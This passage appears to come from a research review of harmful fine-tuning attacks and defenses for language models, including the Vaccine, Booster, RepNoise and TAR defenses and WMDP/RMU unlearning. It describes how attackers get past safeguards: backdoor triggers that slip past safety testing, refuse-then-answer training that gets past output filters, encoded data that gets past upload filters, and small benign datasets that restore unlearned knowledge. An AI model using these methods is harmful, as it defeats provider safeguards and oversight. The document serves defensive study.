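The result for harmless data is weaker, and it depends on the data and the training settings. Qi and colleagues saw more damage with larger updates and smaller batches. When Huang and colleagues trained a model only on SST2, a set of sentences labeled as positive or negative, or only on school mathematics problems, its answers to harmful requests hardly changed. Alpaca and Dolly consist of instructions with helpful answers, so they may teach a model to comply in general. Qi and colleagues suggest this as one explanation, and suggest as another that the model forgets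 some of its earlier safety training.

Earlier safety work had left out attackers who fine-tune the model. Qi and colleagues describe that work as an effort to restrict what a fixed model does when people use it. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, had meant searching for inputs that produced harmful outputs, from the prompts that people wrote for Anthropic in 2022 to the GCG suffixes of 2023. That scope was sensible while users could only send prompts. But Meta recommended fine-tuning for custom products in its Llama 2 guide, and OpenAI had just opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, so the tests no longer covered everything users could do. The harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used came from Anthropic's red-teaming data.

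### What each attacker controls

A customer of a fine-tuning service and the owner of a downloaded model can train on the same harmful examples, but they control different steps.

| Step | Who controls it in a service | Who controls it with open weights | Possible defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | Provider | Developer | Remove dangerous text from the training data, or make refusals harder to undo |
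| Choosing new examples | User, but the provider can remove some | User | Filter the examples (service only) |
| Fine-tuning | Provider | User | Add examples of refusals, or limit how far the weights move (service only) |
| Checking the result | Provider | User | Test the model and repair it (service only) |
| Running the model | Provider | User | Filter prompts and answers (service only) |

When Qi and colleagues added 100 examples of safe behavior to the 100 harmful examples used for fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. A provider can add safe examples to every customer's data, but someone who has downloaded the weights and wants harmful answers will leave them out. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to build in any protection before release. RepNoise and TAR are two attempts to do this.

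Some defenses for services also act at this early stage. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, observed that fine-tuning on harmful data shifts the model's internal representations of requests it had learned to refuse. They therefore train the model to keep refusing under the worst shift of a limited size:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|e\|\le\rho}\ f_e(w)$$

In this formula, *w* stands for the weights, *e* for the shift, ρ for its largest allowed size and *f* for the model's error on examples of refusals. Adversarial training of image classifiers has the same form, but there the rules of the problem limit the attacker to small changes. Fine-tuning has no such limit. A provider can keep the shift small by training briefly and in small steps, but someone who has downloaded the model can keep training until the shift exceeds ρ.

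Real services don't always match the threat models researchers assume. Huang and colleagues assume that users can't choose the training settings, but users of the OpenAI service that Qi and colleagues attacked could choose the number of passes over the data. With the obedient character, three passes made GPT-3.5 Turbo give harmful answers to 7.3% of requests, and ten passes raised that to 87.3%. A defense tested only on short training could have looked strong but failed against an ordinary customer who chose more passes.

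### A survey that prepares authors for reviewers

Huang and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote their survey partly out of frustration with reviewers who, they reported, had misunderstood the setting and rejected papers over it. An appendix to the early version answers seven questions and is meant to help authors respond when reviewers challenge their setup, assumptions or attack setting. The answers draw on what they call the authors' "bitter submission experience".

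These are the authors' accounts of their own rejections. The appendix doesn't name the papers or conferences or quote any reviews, so readers can't check whether a reviewer misunderstood the setting or understood it and disagreed. The group's defense *Vaccine* appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, and ICLR chose another of its defenses, *Booster*, for a talk in 2025. Reviews of those papers can't show why another conference rejected a paper. If the rejections came from NeurIPS, the reviews are public only if the authors agreed to release them.

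One complaint is about the data a paper assumes the defender has. This could be harmful questions paired with refusals, harmful questions paired with harmful answers, or ordinary questions paired with ordinary answers. According to Huang and colleagues, a paper can be rejected even if it assumes only the first kind. They reply that designing safety training without such data is almost impossible. That seems right, since any provider that has taught a model to refuse must already have some.

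Assuming a set of harmful answers is more debatable. Huang, Hu and colleagues, in *Booster*, need one because they simulate the attack during safety training. As the survey presents it, *Booster* minimizes

$$f(w)+\lambda\left(h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right)$$

where *h* is the model's error in reproducing harmful answers, α is the size of one training step and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The large bracket measures how much one step of harmful training would improve the model at giving harmful answers, and *Booster* tries to keep that improvement small. The survey assumes that the defender's harmful examples come from the same distribution as the attacker's, though they are not the same examples. A real attacker may bring a kind of harmful data that the provider has never seen. A reviewer who objects to this assumption has understood the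 setting perfectly well.

Reviewers also ask which model the authors started from. Huang and colleagues prefer to start from the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, and train it themselves to refuse harmful requests. Meta's chat version already refuses them, but outsiders don't know exactly how Meta trained it, so a defense might work because of some unknown part of that training. Huang and colleagues warn that reviewers may still want results for the chat version because most other papers use it.

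Starting from the basic model gives a cleaner experiment, but the survey's example of safety training uses only 1,000 examples, far fewer than commercial developers use. A defense that helps a lightly trained model may add little to a heavily trained one. Testing both versions would answer the objection, if the researchers have the resources.

Reviewers also often ask for training methods that take much more computing power than the ones a paper used. Many of these papers use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical LoRA of rank 8 trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Huang and colleagues tell authors who use LoRA that reviewers will very likely ask for full fine-tuning or for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers.

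Whether this request is fair depends on the attacker. In a fine-tuning service, the provider picks the training method, so a provider that uses only LoRA needs a defense that works with LoRA. Someone who downloads a model picks the method themselves, and may choose full fine-tuning because it defeats the defense. Omitting the requested experiment is therefore a minor gap in a paper about services but a serious one in a paper about open weights.

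In their survey, Huang and colleagues recommend GPT-4 for scoring answers, partly because reviewers are less likely to question it. For groups that can't pay for it, they suggest a free moderation model, but warn that reviewers will probably ask for GPT-4 anyway. Authors who follow this advice may choose a measurement because reviewers are used to it, whether or not it is the best one for their experiment.

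### Why would users attack their own model?

Huang and colleagues argue that a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service could produce harmful answers on purpose to get the provider into legal trouble, since the answers come from the provider's servers. They cite SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, as the sort of law that would make this possible, although the governor vetoed it in September 2024. They think customers more often upload harmful examples by accident because they haven't checked their data.

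For open weights, they object that the provider isn't clearly responsible for what a model says after users fine-tune it and run it themselves, so they see no clear reason for the provider to worry. They add that defense in this setting is very hard. In their extreme example, a user takes a model that was never safe and claims to have made it by fine-tuning the provider's release, which no defense could prevent.

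The question about responsibility and the extreme example are both about who gets blamed. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon has no interest in blaming anybody and will probably keep the model private. The LessWrong forum post *immunization against harmful fine tuning attacks* starts from this attacker and describes "bad actors purposely training them towards harmful ends". This attacker uses the model as a tool, so it makes little sense to ask why they would attack it. Huang and colleagues do describe open-weight attackers in another appendix, but the motive they give there is also to blame the publisher.

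Reviewers are right that defense is much harder once the attacker controls the training. That is a reason to doubt claims of success, but it doesn't make the attacker unrealistic. Yang and colleagues needed only an hour on one GPU to undo a model's safety training, and a developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights.

### Should reviewers reject a paper over its attacker?

Huang and colleagues criticize the open-weight setting, but they ask reviewers not to reject a paper mainly for its choice of attacker and to concentrate on technical correctness instead. The request is generous, because it mainly protects researchers who chose the open-weight setting, and Huang and colleagues give RepNoise and TAR as examples.

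Their reason is that a method designed for one setting usually extends easily to a fine-tuning service. This is largely true of defenses built into the weights. If safety training survives an attacker who controls everything, a provider can use the same training in a service, where the attacker controls less. It is less true of attacks, since an attack that needs an unusual training method won't work when the provider chooses the method. Defenses designed for a service also don't always extend to models that people download, which a filter on uploaded data, for example, can't protect.

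Reviewers have good reason to be lenient when a problem is new. In early 2023, a reviewer who thought of attackers as people typing prompts might have dismissed an attack that retrains the model, but within a year such attacks were a standard concern. Reviewers who haven't agreed on a setting can also reject the same defense for opposite reasons, one finding its attacker too weak and another finding it too strong. The authors can't satisfy both, and may move to a better-established problem even if it matters less.

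A reviewer who looks only at technical correctness has to accept a sound experiment even if no provider will face the attacker it studies. Gilmer and colleagues had already criticized research on image classifiers for studying unrealistic attackers. The choice of attacker also determines how a result can be used. An evaluation that fixes training at three passes could be technically flawless and still not show a provider what happens when customers choose ten.

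The plea goes too far if it stops reviewers from objecting when a paper's claims go beyond the attacker tested. If the authors tested a defense against customers of a service and present it as protection for open-weight models, a reviewer should insist that they narrow the claim or run more tests. If the claim matches the attacker, an objection to the setting is a judgment about whether the problem is worth studying. Reviewers can reasonably make that judgment, but they should be slower to reject a paper over it, particularly when the field's products change every few months.

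### What the 2026 version leaves out

Huang and colleagues have kept revising the survey. The 2026 version, which they prepared for submission to an ACM publication, still has the list of questions, but much of the material about reviewers is gone.

| Topic | Early version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the answers | Help when reviewers question the setup | Questions "that might be of interest to the readers" |
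| Data | Reviewers may reject even the minimal assumption | Lists the kinds of data only |
| Starting model | Reviewers may ask for the chat version | Gives the arguments for each version |
| Training method | Reviewers will very likely ask for costlier methods | Ranks the methods only |
| Open-weight setting | Two objections, then the plea for leniency | The two objections only |

The survey doesn't explain these changes. The authors may have wanted a more formal tone for a journal, reviewers may have asked for one, or the setting may have become familiar enough that the complaints no longer seemed necessary.

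The early version of the survey argued that the open-weight setting was badly motivated, but asked reviewers not to reject papers for using it. The 2026 version keeps the argument and drops the request, so a reviewer could now cite the survey to support rejecting a paper on open-weight defenses.

The 2026 version defines the threat model more clearly. It treats the customer's data as a mixture in which a share *p* of the examples is harmful. Because *p* may be zero, accidental damage from harmless data is a special case of the same problem. The 2026 version also compares the attacks used to test each defense in its original paper. Almost all the defenses were tested only against what Huang and colleagues call "vanilla" attacks, which use plainly harmful examples or ordinary harmless ones, although attackers of fine-tuning services were using other methods by then.

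### How attacks on fine-tuning services developed

After the first attacks, OpenAI, Google and other providers began filtering the data customers upload. Qi and colleagues had already found reasons to doubt that filtering would be enough. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 of their 100 harmful instructions, and the check on its fine-tuning service at the time flagged none of the examples. GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score, so a better filter was possible. But none of the tools they tried, including GPT-4, flagged the ten examples of the obedient character.

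Huang and colleagues tested a moderation model that missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. At that miss rate, an attacker who uploads 130 harmful examples can expect about ten to get through, as many as Qi and colleagues needed to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo. A provider could respond by refusing the whole upload once the filter has flagged 120 examples, but this works only if the attacker's examples look harmful individually.

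Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, studied attackers whose training examples look harmless. "Pointwise" defenses judge each training example or answer separately. Earlier attackers had evaded such filters with encoded text, but the encoding itself looked suspicious. An attacker can instead hide information in the choice between ordinary words, so that each example and answer looks innocent and only the pattern across them carries the harmful content. Davies and colleagues conclude that pointwise detection is fundamentally limited, which means a more accurate filter of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem.

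Huang and colleagues point out that the attack so far works only for multiple-choice questions, so it can't produce a page of instructions. But the attacker is an ordinary paying customer who needs no special access. Providers who rely on pointwise filters don't account for this realistic attacker, though perhaps not yet a very dangerous one.

Davies and colleagues also describe a second layer of protection, content filters around the finished model. NOICE, another 2025 attack in the survey, was designed to get past defenses that act on the model's answers. Many earlier attacks taught the model to begin its answers by agreeing, and a defense that protects the first few words can stop those. NOICE uses harmless examples to teach the model to refuse first and then answer anyway, so the harmful part comes after the protected words. The initial refusal also got answers past Llama Guard, a widely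 used filter for model outputs. The attack cost $85 in API credits, and its designers report a success rate on GPT-4o seven times that of earlier fine-tuning attacks. OpenAI paid them a $2,000 bounty for reporting it.

A defense that protects the opening words looks excellent when every attack it is tested against changes those words. As with the prompt injection filters, the tests covered the attacks people already knew about.

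A provider can also test a fine-tuned model before the customer may use it. Qi and colleagues got around this as early as 2023 with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches the harmful behavior on. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples with a trigger phrase and 100 refusals without it. In an ordinary safety test, the model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests, close to the original model's 1.8%. With the trigger added, it gave harmful answers to 63.3%.

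These attacks all stay within the service setting that Huang and colleagues defend as the realistic one, where the customer supplies data and writes prompts and the provider does everything else. Agreeing on who the attacker is therefore didn't settle how to test a defense. In *Panacea*, which presents a later defense that the survey's first author helped design, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that mainstream defenses meant to "vaccinate" a model in advance are fragile, and that the model can still learn harmful knowledge in a few fine-tuning steps.

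Zloczower and colleagues (2026) studied 15 recent defenses against harmful fine-tuning, covering both services and open weights, and reached a broader conclusion. They argue that the defenses all hide or misdirect the path to harmful behavior but leave the behavior itself in the model. Earlier tests had mostly used static attacks, but they broke defenses of several types with a single adaptive attack. This criticism concerns technical correctness, the standard that Huang and colleagues wanted reviewers to apply, and reviewers could have raised it whichever attacker the defenses' authors had chosen.

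## Unlearning: hazardous knowledge tested only by asking questions

Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. Unlearning targets the knowledge itself, so that a jailbroken or retrained model would have nothing dangerous to reveal. Most earlier research on unlearning was about privacy and data removal. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes unlearning as the ability to "selectively forget or suppress" specific types of knowledge. The difference matters for security because an attacker may find a way around suppression but cannot extract knowledge the model has forgotten.

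### A benchmark and a method

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote to stand in for dangerous knowledge without revealing it. The model's answer to each question is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it scores highest. Unlearning counts as successful if accuracy falls close to the 25% expected from guessing while the model keeps its general abilities, including its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

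The method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), works on the model's internal representations at one layer:

1. Pick a random direction *u* and keep it throughout training.
2. Feed the model hazardous text, such as the biology papers behind the benchmark's questions, and adjust the weights so that the representation moves toward a large multiple of *u*.
3. Feed it ordinary text from Wikipedia, and adjust the weights to keep the representation as it was in the original model.
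4. Change weights only in that layer and the two before it.

If *M*(*x*) is the original model's representation of a text *x* and *M′*(*x*) the new model's, training tries to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|M'(h)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\|M'(s)-M(s)\|^2$$

where *h* is hazardous text, *s* is ordinary text, *c* sets how far to push and α how strongly to protect everything else. When a question touches on a hazardous subject, the later layers receive a meaningless input and the model answers badly. Circuit breakers, which some of the same researchers published three months later, work in much the same way.

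The first version of the paper used a more elaborate method, CUT, which computed the difference between the model's representations of two sentences, one calling it a novice at some hazardous skill and the other calling it an expert. CUT then added that difference to the original representation to make the model more like a novice. Within days of the code's release, two outside researchers, Samuel Marks and Oam Patel, pointed out a simpler formula. The preprint now lists them as authors, although ICML's record does not. One of the original authors said publicly that the simplification didn't affect performance. If a random direction works as well as one meant to point toward a novice, the training probably scrambles the representation rather than producing anything like a novice's ignorance.

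These are the accuracies in percent that Li and colleagues reported in the first version, using CUT on two open-weight models:

| Test | Zephyr 7B, before | After | Yi 34B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
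| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

RMU reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions nearly to the level of guessing. Three other methods tested on Zephyr were much worse at doing this while keeping general scores high. Li and colleagues had also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after RMU. But the models also lost most of their knowledge of introductory virology and much of their knowledge of computer security, which people need for legitimate work.

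### What the paper claimed about attackers

Li and colleagues chose question accuracy as their main measure because they assumed an attacker who uses the model through an API. This attacker can see the model's output and the scores behind it, but can't retrain the model or read its internal representations.

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on half of the questions to read the right answer from the model's representations at each layer. On the other half, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers concluded that CUT "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". They also ran GCG, the suffix search, on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. It got answers from the original Yi model in under 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

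The WMDP paper also tested fine-tuning after unlearning, which restored the model's cybersecurity score. The first version reports this result in an appendix, along with the statement that CUT doesn't reduce the risk from open models, while the main section on robustness covers only GCG. The May 2024 revision moved this limit into the main text. It describes fine-tuning after unlearning as "not covered by our threat model", because the company behind a closed model can always apply unlearning immediately before serving it. The discussion section adds that relearning, meaning further training that restores the unlearned knowledge, remains an unsolved problem for open models. ICML published no reviews that year, so readers can't tell whether a reviewer asked for the change.

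The appendix is unclear about which collection of texts the team used for fine-tuning. The body of the appendix describes one about ordinary computing topics, such as databases and operating systems, but the chart's caption names the one about hacking. The difference matters because the model may have just relearned hacking if the team used the hacking texts, but must have known it all along if they used the ordinary ones.

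Short descriptions of the work contained stronger claims than the paper. When it announced the benchmark, the Center for AI Safety described CUT as a method "which removes hazardous knowledge". By November 2026, Li and colleagues had updated the preprint's abstract to mention a newer White House policy but had not added any mention of fine-tuning.

### Ten unrelated examples

Łucki and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked RMU and other unlearning methods. Fine-tuning an RMU model on just ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subjects recovered most of its hazardous capabilities. Removing certain directions from the model's internal representations had the same effect. Jailbreaks that earlier researchers had reported as useless against unlearning also worked when applied more carefully.

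Ten examples unrelated to virology can't teach a model virology, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights. That fits how RMU works, since it changes only three layers. Fabien Roger, who had criticized the circuit breakers paper for lacking a baseline, made this objection publicly in June 2024, pointing out that the other 29 of the 32 layers still held most of the harmful information. A WMDP co-author largely agreed and had come to see RMU as closer to a circuit breaker, one that destroys some information the model needs to use its knowledge but doesn't erase the knowledge itself.

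The fine-tuning result is an out-of-scope break, and Li and colleagues had already reported a version of it. A jailbreak that gets the knowledge out is an in-scope break, because Li and colleagues had argued that a jailbroken model would be harmless after unlearning, since it would "lack the knowledge", and had tested this with GCG. Their test was too weak to support the claim, since it used only two questions and an attack designed to overcome refusals, not to recover scrambled knowledge.

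Łucki and colleagues also question whether unlearning has any advantage over ordinary safety training. Qi and colleagues needed ten harmful examples to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and a provider might notice harmful examples in an upload. The ten examples that undid RMU contain nothing that a filter for hazardous content would flag. The comparison is loose because the models and methods differ, but it gives no reason to think RMU is harder to undo than refusal training.

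### Removed or hidden?

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test for this question. Suppose a model is meant to have forgotten the birthdays of 100 people. The attacker gets 80 of the birthdays, fine-tunes the model on them, and then asks for the other 20. The 80 birthdays give no information about the other 20, so if the model now gets those right more often than by guessing, they were still in its weights. In a forum post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger explains that the fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer, which helps only if the information is still there.

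For knowledge that models learned during their original training, the attack recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. That figure includes lucky guesses. If a model scored 65% on a four-choice test before unlearning, recovering 88% of that would bring it to about 57%. With the 25% expected from guessing subtracted from both scores, the attacker would have regained about four-fifths of what the model knew.

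One of the four datasets gave a different result. It consisted of randomly generated names and birthdays, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. According to the forum post, an ICLR reviewer's comment led them to discover that some names appeared twice with different birthdays. After they fixed this and reran the experiment, their attack could no longer recover anything, so unlearning seemed to have really removed these facts. The results on the other three datasets, which cover knowledge from the model's original training, stayed the same.

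Deeb and Roger warn that tests on facts a model learned in a separate fine-tuning phase may overestimate how robust unlearning is. Researchers may prefer such facts because they can easily tell exactly what the model learned and when. But a developer worried about weapons needs to remove knowledge that the model absorbed from its original training data, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that this is much harder.

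Their test is also conclusive only when the facts come back, because the weights must then have held them. If the facts don't come back, a stronger attack might still recover them.

Low accuracy on questions is weaker evidence of unlearning than a failed attack of this kind. A model will score about 25% if it lacks the knowledge, but also if it has the knowledge and can't retrieve it, or if it recognizes a dangerous subject and picks a letter at random. A score far below 25% would show that the model still has the knowledge, because it would have to be avoiding the right answers. WMDP is therefore a good test for the presence of hazardous knowledge but a poor one for its absence, although researchers use it for both.

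The linear probes had a similar limitation. A probe detects only what the model has computed about a particular text, not what its weights would compute from a better input. RMU scrambles the representation partway through the network, so the later layers probably never retrieve the answer. The probe therefore detects nothing, even though the weights that store the answer are intact.

### When hiding is enough

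A provider that keeps its model on its own servers can reasonably reply that it doesn't need to remove hazardous knowledge. Its users can't edit weights or internal representations, so making the knowledge inaccessible to them is nearly as safe as removing it. Li and colleagues had this case in mind. They also propose giving vetted researchers access to the original model and everyone else access to the unlearned one, which would reduce the harm from losing knowledge of virology and computer security.

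Fine-tuning services complicate the reply, because a customer may be able to bring the knowledge back with a few harmless examples if the provider applies unlearning only before fine-tuning. The provider can defeat that attack by applying unlearning again after each customer's fine-tuning, unless the customer has found training data that makes the knowledge survive. Repeating the procedure should take little compute, since Li and colleagues never tried more than 1,000 training steps. It might undo some of the improvement a legitimate customer wanted from fine-tuning, particularly one who works in biology or security.

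Hidden knowledge also has to stay hidden in ordinary conversation. Łucki and colleagues' jailbreaks are evidence that it doesn't always. The paid human testers who broke circuit breakers over several turns also got supposedly unlearned knowledge out of a model through a chat window. For a hosted model, this kind of unlearning is probably best seen as one more obstacle alongside refusals and filters. It may be worthwhile if it fails under different attacks than they do, but question accuracy can't show whether it does either.

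None of this helps once a company publishes the weights. The exclusion then meets all three conditions for one that matters: the excluded attacker is anyone who downloads the model, the attack takes ten examples, and the claim that the hazardous knowledge is gone no longer holds.

### Unlearning that resists relearning

Many researchers still measure unlearning by asking the model questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) proposes a new method and compares it with RMU on WMDP, measuring forgetting by accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions. The new method scores lower than RMU on those questions and slightly higher on MMLU. The attack budget in that comparison is effectively zero, because nobody tries to recover the knowledge. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 unlearning methods in AI agents, identifies the general problem. Methods that change a model's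 weights rely on the assumption that its answers to a set of held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows. Methods that leave the weights alone and intervene while the model runs may only suppress its output.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made resistance to relearning the goal. They worked with image classifiers that had to forget particular training pictures. As a control, they trained a classifier from scratch without those pictures, which is infeasible for large language models. This classifier had never seen the pictures, but its general ability let it label about 50% of them correctly. Classifiers that had seen the pictures and then unlearned them also scored around 50%, so the unlearning looked perfect on an ordinary test.

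They then fine-tuned both kinds of classifier on the retained pictures and none of the forgotten ones. The classifier trained from scratch stayed at 50%, while the unlearned ones rose to nearly 100% across a wide variety of unlearning methods.

Two properties of the weights predicted how well a classifier would resist. One is the distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ. The other concerns the models on the straight line between them,

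$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_u,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

If models with weights on the straight line between those of the original and unlearned models all work about as well as those two, the two are "linearly connected", and further training can presumably turn the unlearned model back into the original without much difficulty. Siddiqui and colleagues used this finding to design methods that regulate the weights during unlearning, and reported better resistance than any earlier method they compared. If the same holds for language models, changing only three layers, as RMU does, would be a poor start. But a result about forgetting individual pictures may not carry over to forgetting virology, which a language model has learned from thousands of overlapping texts.

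The attacker in Siddiqui and colleagues' main experiment had plenty of data on everything the classifier was meant to keep. An attacker who wants a weapon can also get data on the subject that was removed, such as textbooks and published papers, and no unlearning method can stop a model from learning the subject again from those. A reasonable standard is that relearning should take about as much data and computation as teaching the subject to a model that never knew it. For language models, the closest equivalent to Siddiqui and colleagues' control is a model whose developers filtered the dangerous text out of its original training data. Testing any method against that standard requires giving the attacker hundreds or thousands of training steps rather than ten examples.

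## Tamper-resistant models: how long the attacker is allowed to train

Researchers who build tamper resistance into open-weight models accept that no safeguard can stop a model from relearning a dangerous subject if the attacker trains it for long enough. They assume that people who download the weights may fine-tune them, and claim only that the safeguards will survive a certain amount of fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the realistic goal as making harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

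The value of such a claim depends on the attack budget, which these papers usually count in training steps. In one step, the attacker runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights once. The attacker also chooses the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment.

### What an "immunized" model has to do

Rosati and colleagues proposed an early definition in *Immunization against Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks* (2024). Let *h*(θₜ) be the model's harmfulness after *t* steps of the attack, and φ the most harmfulness the defender will tolerate. The model resists the attack for *T* steps if

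$$h(\theta_t)\le\varphi\quad\text{for every } t\le T$$

A model has strong resistance if this holds for any *T*, and weak resistance if it holds only up to some limit. Rosati and colleagues added three more conditions. The model should stay as useful as before (stability), resist harmful data that the defender didn't train on (generalization), and ideally still allow harmless fine-tuning (trainability). Without the stability condition, a developer could defend a model simply by replacing its weights with random numbers.

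Nobody expects strong resistance, so the practical question is how many training steps, *T*, a defense can survive. That number depends on how the attacker trains. A defense may survive 1,000 steps at one learning rate and fail much sooner at another.

### RepNoise

Rosati and colleagues also built a defense, RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers toward random noise. It does this at every layer, whereas RMU did something similar at only one. The aim was to remove the harmful information so that fine-tuning could not restore it. The threat model covers an attacker who has the weights and changes them only by fine-tuning, not by other methods such as pruning.

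Rosati and colleagues reported that a version of Llama 2 with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their main tests used learning rates of 0.00003, 0.00006 and 0.00008. An attacker could choose a higher rate, which they acknowledged could break the defense. They titled the preprint *Representation Noising Effectively Prevents Harmful Fine-tuning on LLMs*, but the title in the NeurIPS proceedings has the weaker description "a defence mechanism".

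### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, borrowed the idea behind adversarial training of image classifiers. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this is a form of unlearning that maps dangerous text to random representations. Training then repeats these steps, 750 times in the main experiments:

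1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, measure how far the attack has got.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would get less far.
4. Adjust them as well to preserve the model's behavior on ordinary text.

In simplified form, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimize

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\left[L_{\text{attack}}(A(\theta))\right]+L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

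*A*(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack *A*. The first loss is low when the attack has failed, the second is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities, and λ sets the balance between them. Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the outcome of 64 training steps would take far too much computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, an approximation much like the one BPDA uses to attack image classifiers.

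The choice of the first loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried an earlier method's way of maximizing the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to produce an enormous error in the attacker's first few steps and a low one afterwards. They got better results by maximizing entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

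They also found that simulating longer attacks, up to the 64 steps they used, made the protection last longer. A defender has to simulate an attack hundreds of times, though an attacker only has to carry it out once, so the defender's training budget partly determines *T*.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In the version that Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) published at ICLR, they claimed much less about how long the safeguards last.

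| | 2024 preprint | ICLR 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| How long safeguards last, according to the abstract | "thousands of steps" | "hundreds of steps" |
| Example of the attacker's budget | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Usual length of the test attacks | 1,000 steps, in some cases 5,000 | 500 steps |
| Number of attacks on the biology safeguard | 28 | 26 |
| Average accuracy on hazardous biology after an attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |
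| Jailbreaks | Not mentioned in the threat model | Explicitly excluded |
| Conclusion in the abstract | Tamper resistance "is a tractable problem" | "progress on tamper-resistance is possible" |

In an appendix to the ICLR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues explain what went wrong. The text they used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a lot of hazardous material, which made the first released model vulnerable to certain prompts even without fine-tuning. They trained new models on cleaned data. A fault in a widely used software library had also replaced their chosen random seeds with a default, so the test attacks presented their data only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. Once they fixed this, the results of 1,000-step attacks varied with the order of the data, while resistance over 500 steps stayed consistent for nearly all the attacks.

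The appendix credits outside researchers Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), whose *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* also appeared at ICLR, with finding both the prompt vulnerability and the variation at 1,000 steps. The acknowledgments thank five of these researchers for discussions, including Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 study of fine-tuning attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. As with the probes in the circuit breakers paper, the authors themselves link the revision to outside criticism.

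Even the narrower claim is too strong for the biology safeguard. Of the 26 attacks in the ICLR paper, 18 left accuracy on hazardous biology questions at 30% or less, but six raised it above 50%. The most successful raised it to 68%, compared with 70.5% for the model without a safeguard. A determined attacker can try several methods and keep the best result, so the average of 35.2% is a poor estimate of what they would get. The chemistry and cybersecurity safeguards resisted attack better. The strongest of 24 attacks reached 38% in chemistry and 36% in cybersecurity, compared with 48% and 46% for the model without a safeguard.

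Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that robustness varies for attacks that use LoRA or similar methods, and for some unusual learning rates. They argue that designers can patch such weaknesses. In their example, an attack trains the model first on ordinary text and then on hazardous text. Accuracy after this attack was 58.7% when TAR's training had not simulated it and 29.7% when it had. This is evidence that patching works, but also that TAR's protection depends on the designers anticipating the attack.

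TAR also lowers the model's accuracy on general knowledge, by 10.6 percentage points on average. When TAR did stop an attack, the model usually had poor general knowledge afterwards too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this the attacker's problem, but they admit that it could also happen to a harmless customer who accidentally includes hazardous text in a dataset. Fine-tuning on economics worked as it should, raising economics scores from 59.7% to 64.7% and barely changing the hazardous biology score, though at a tenth of the learning rate used in many of the attacks.

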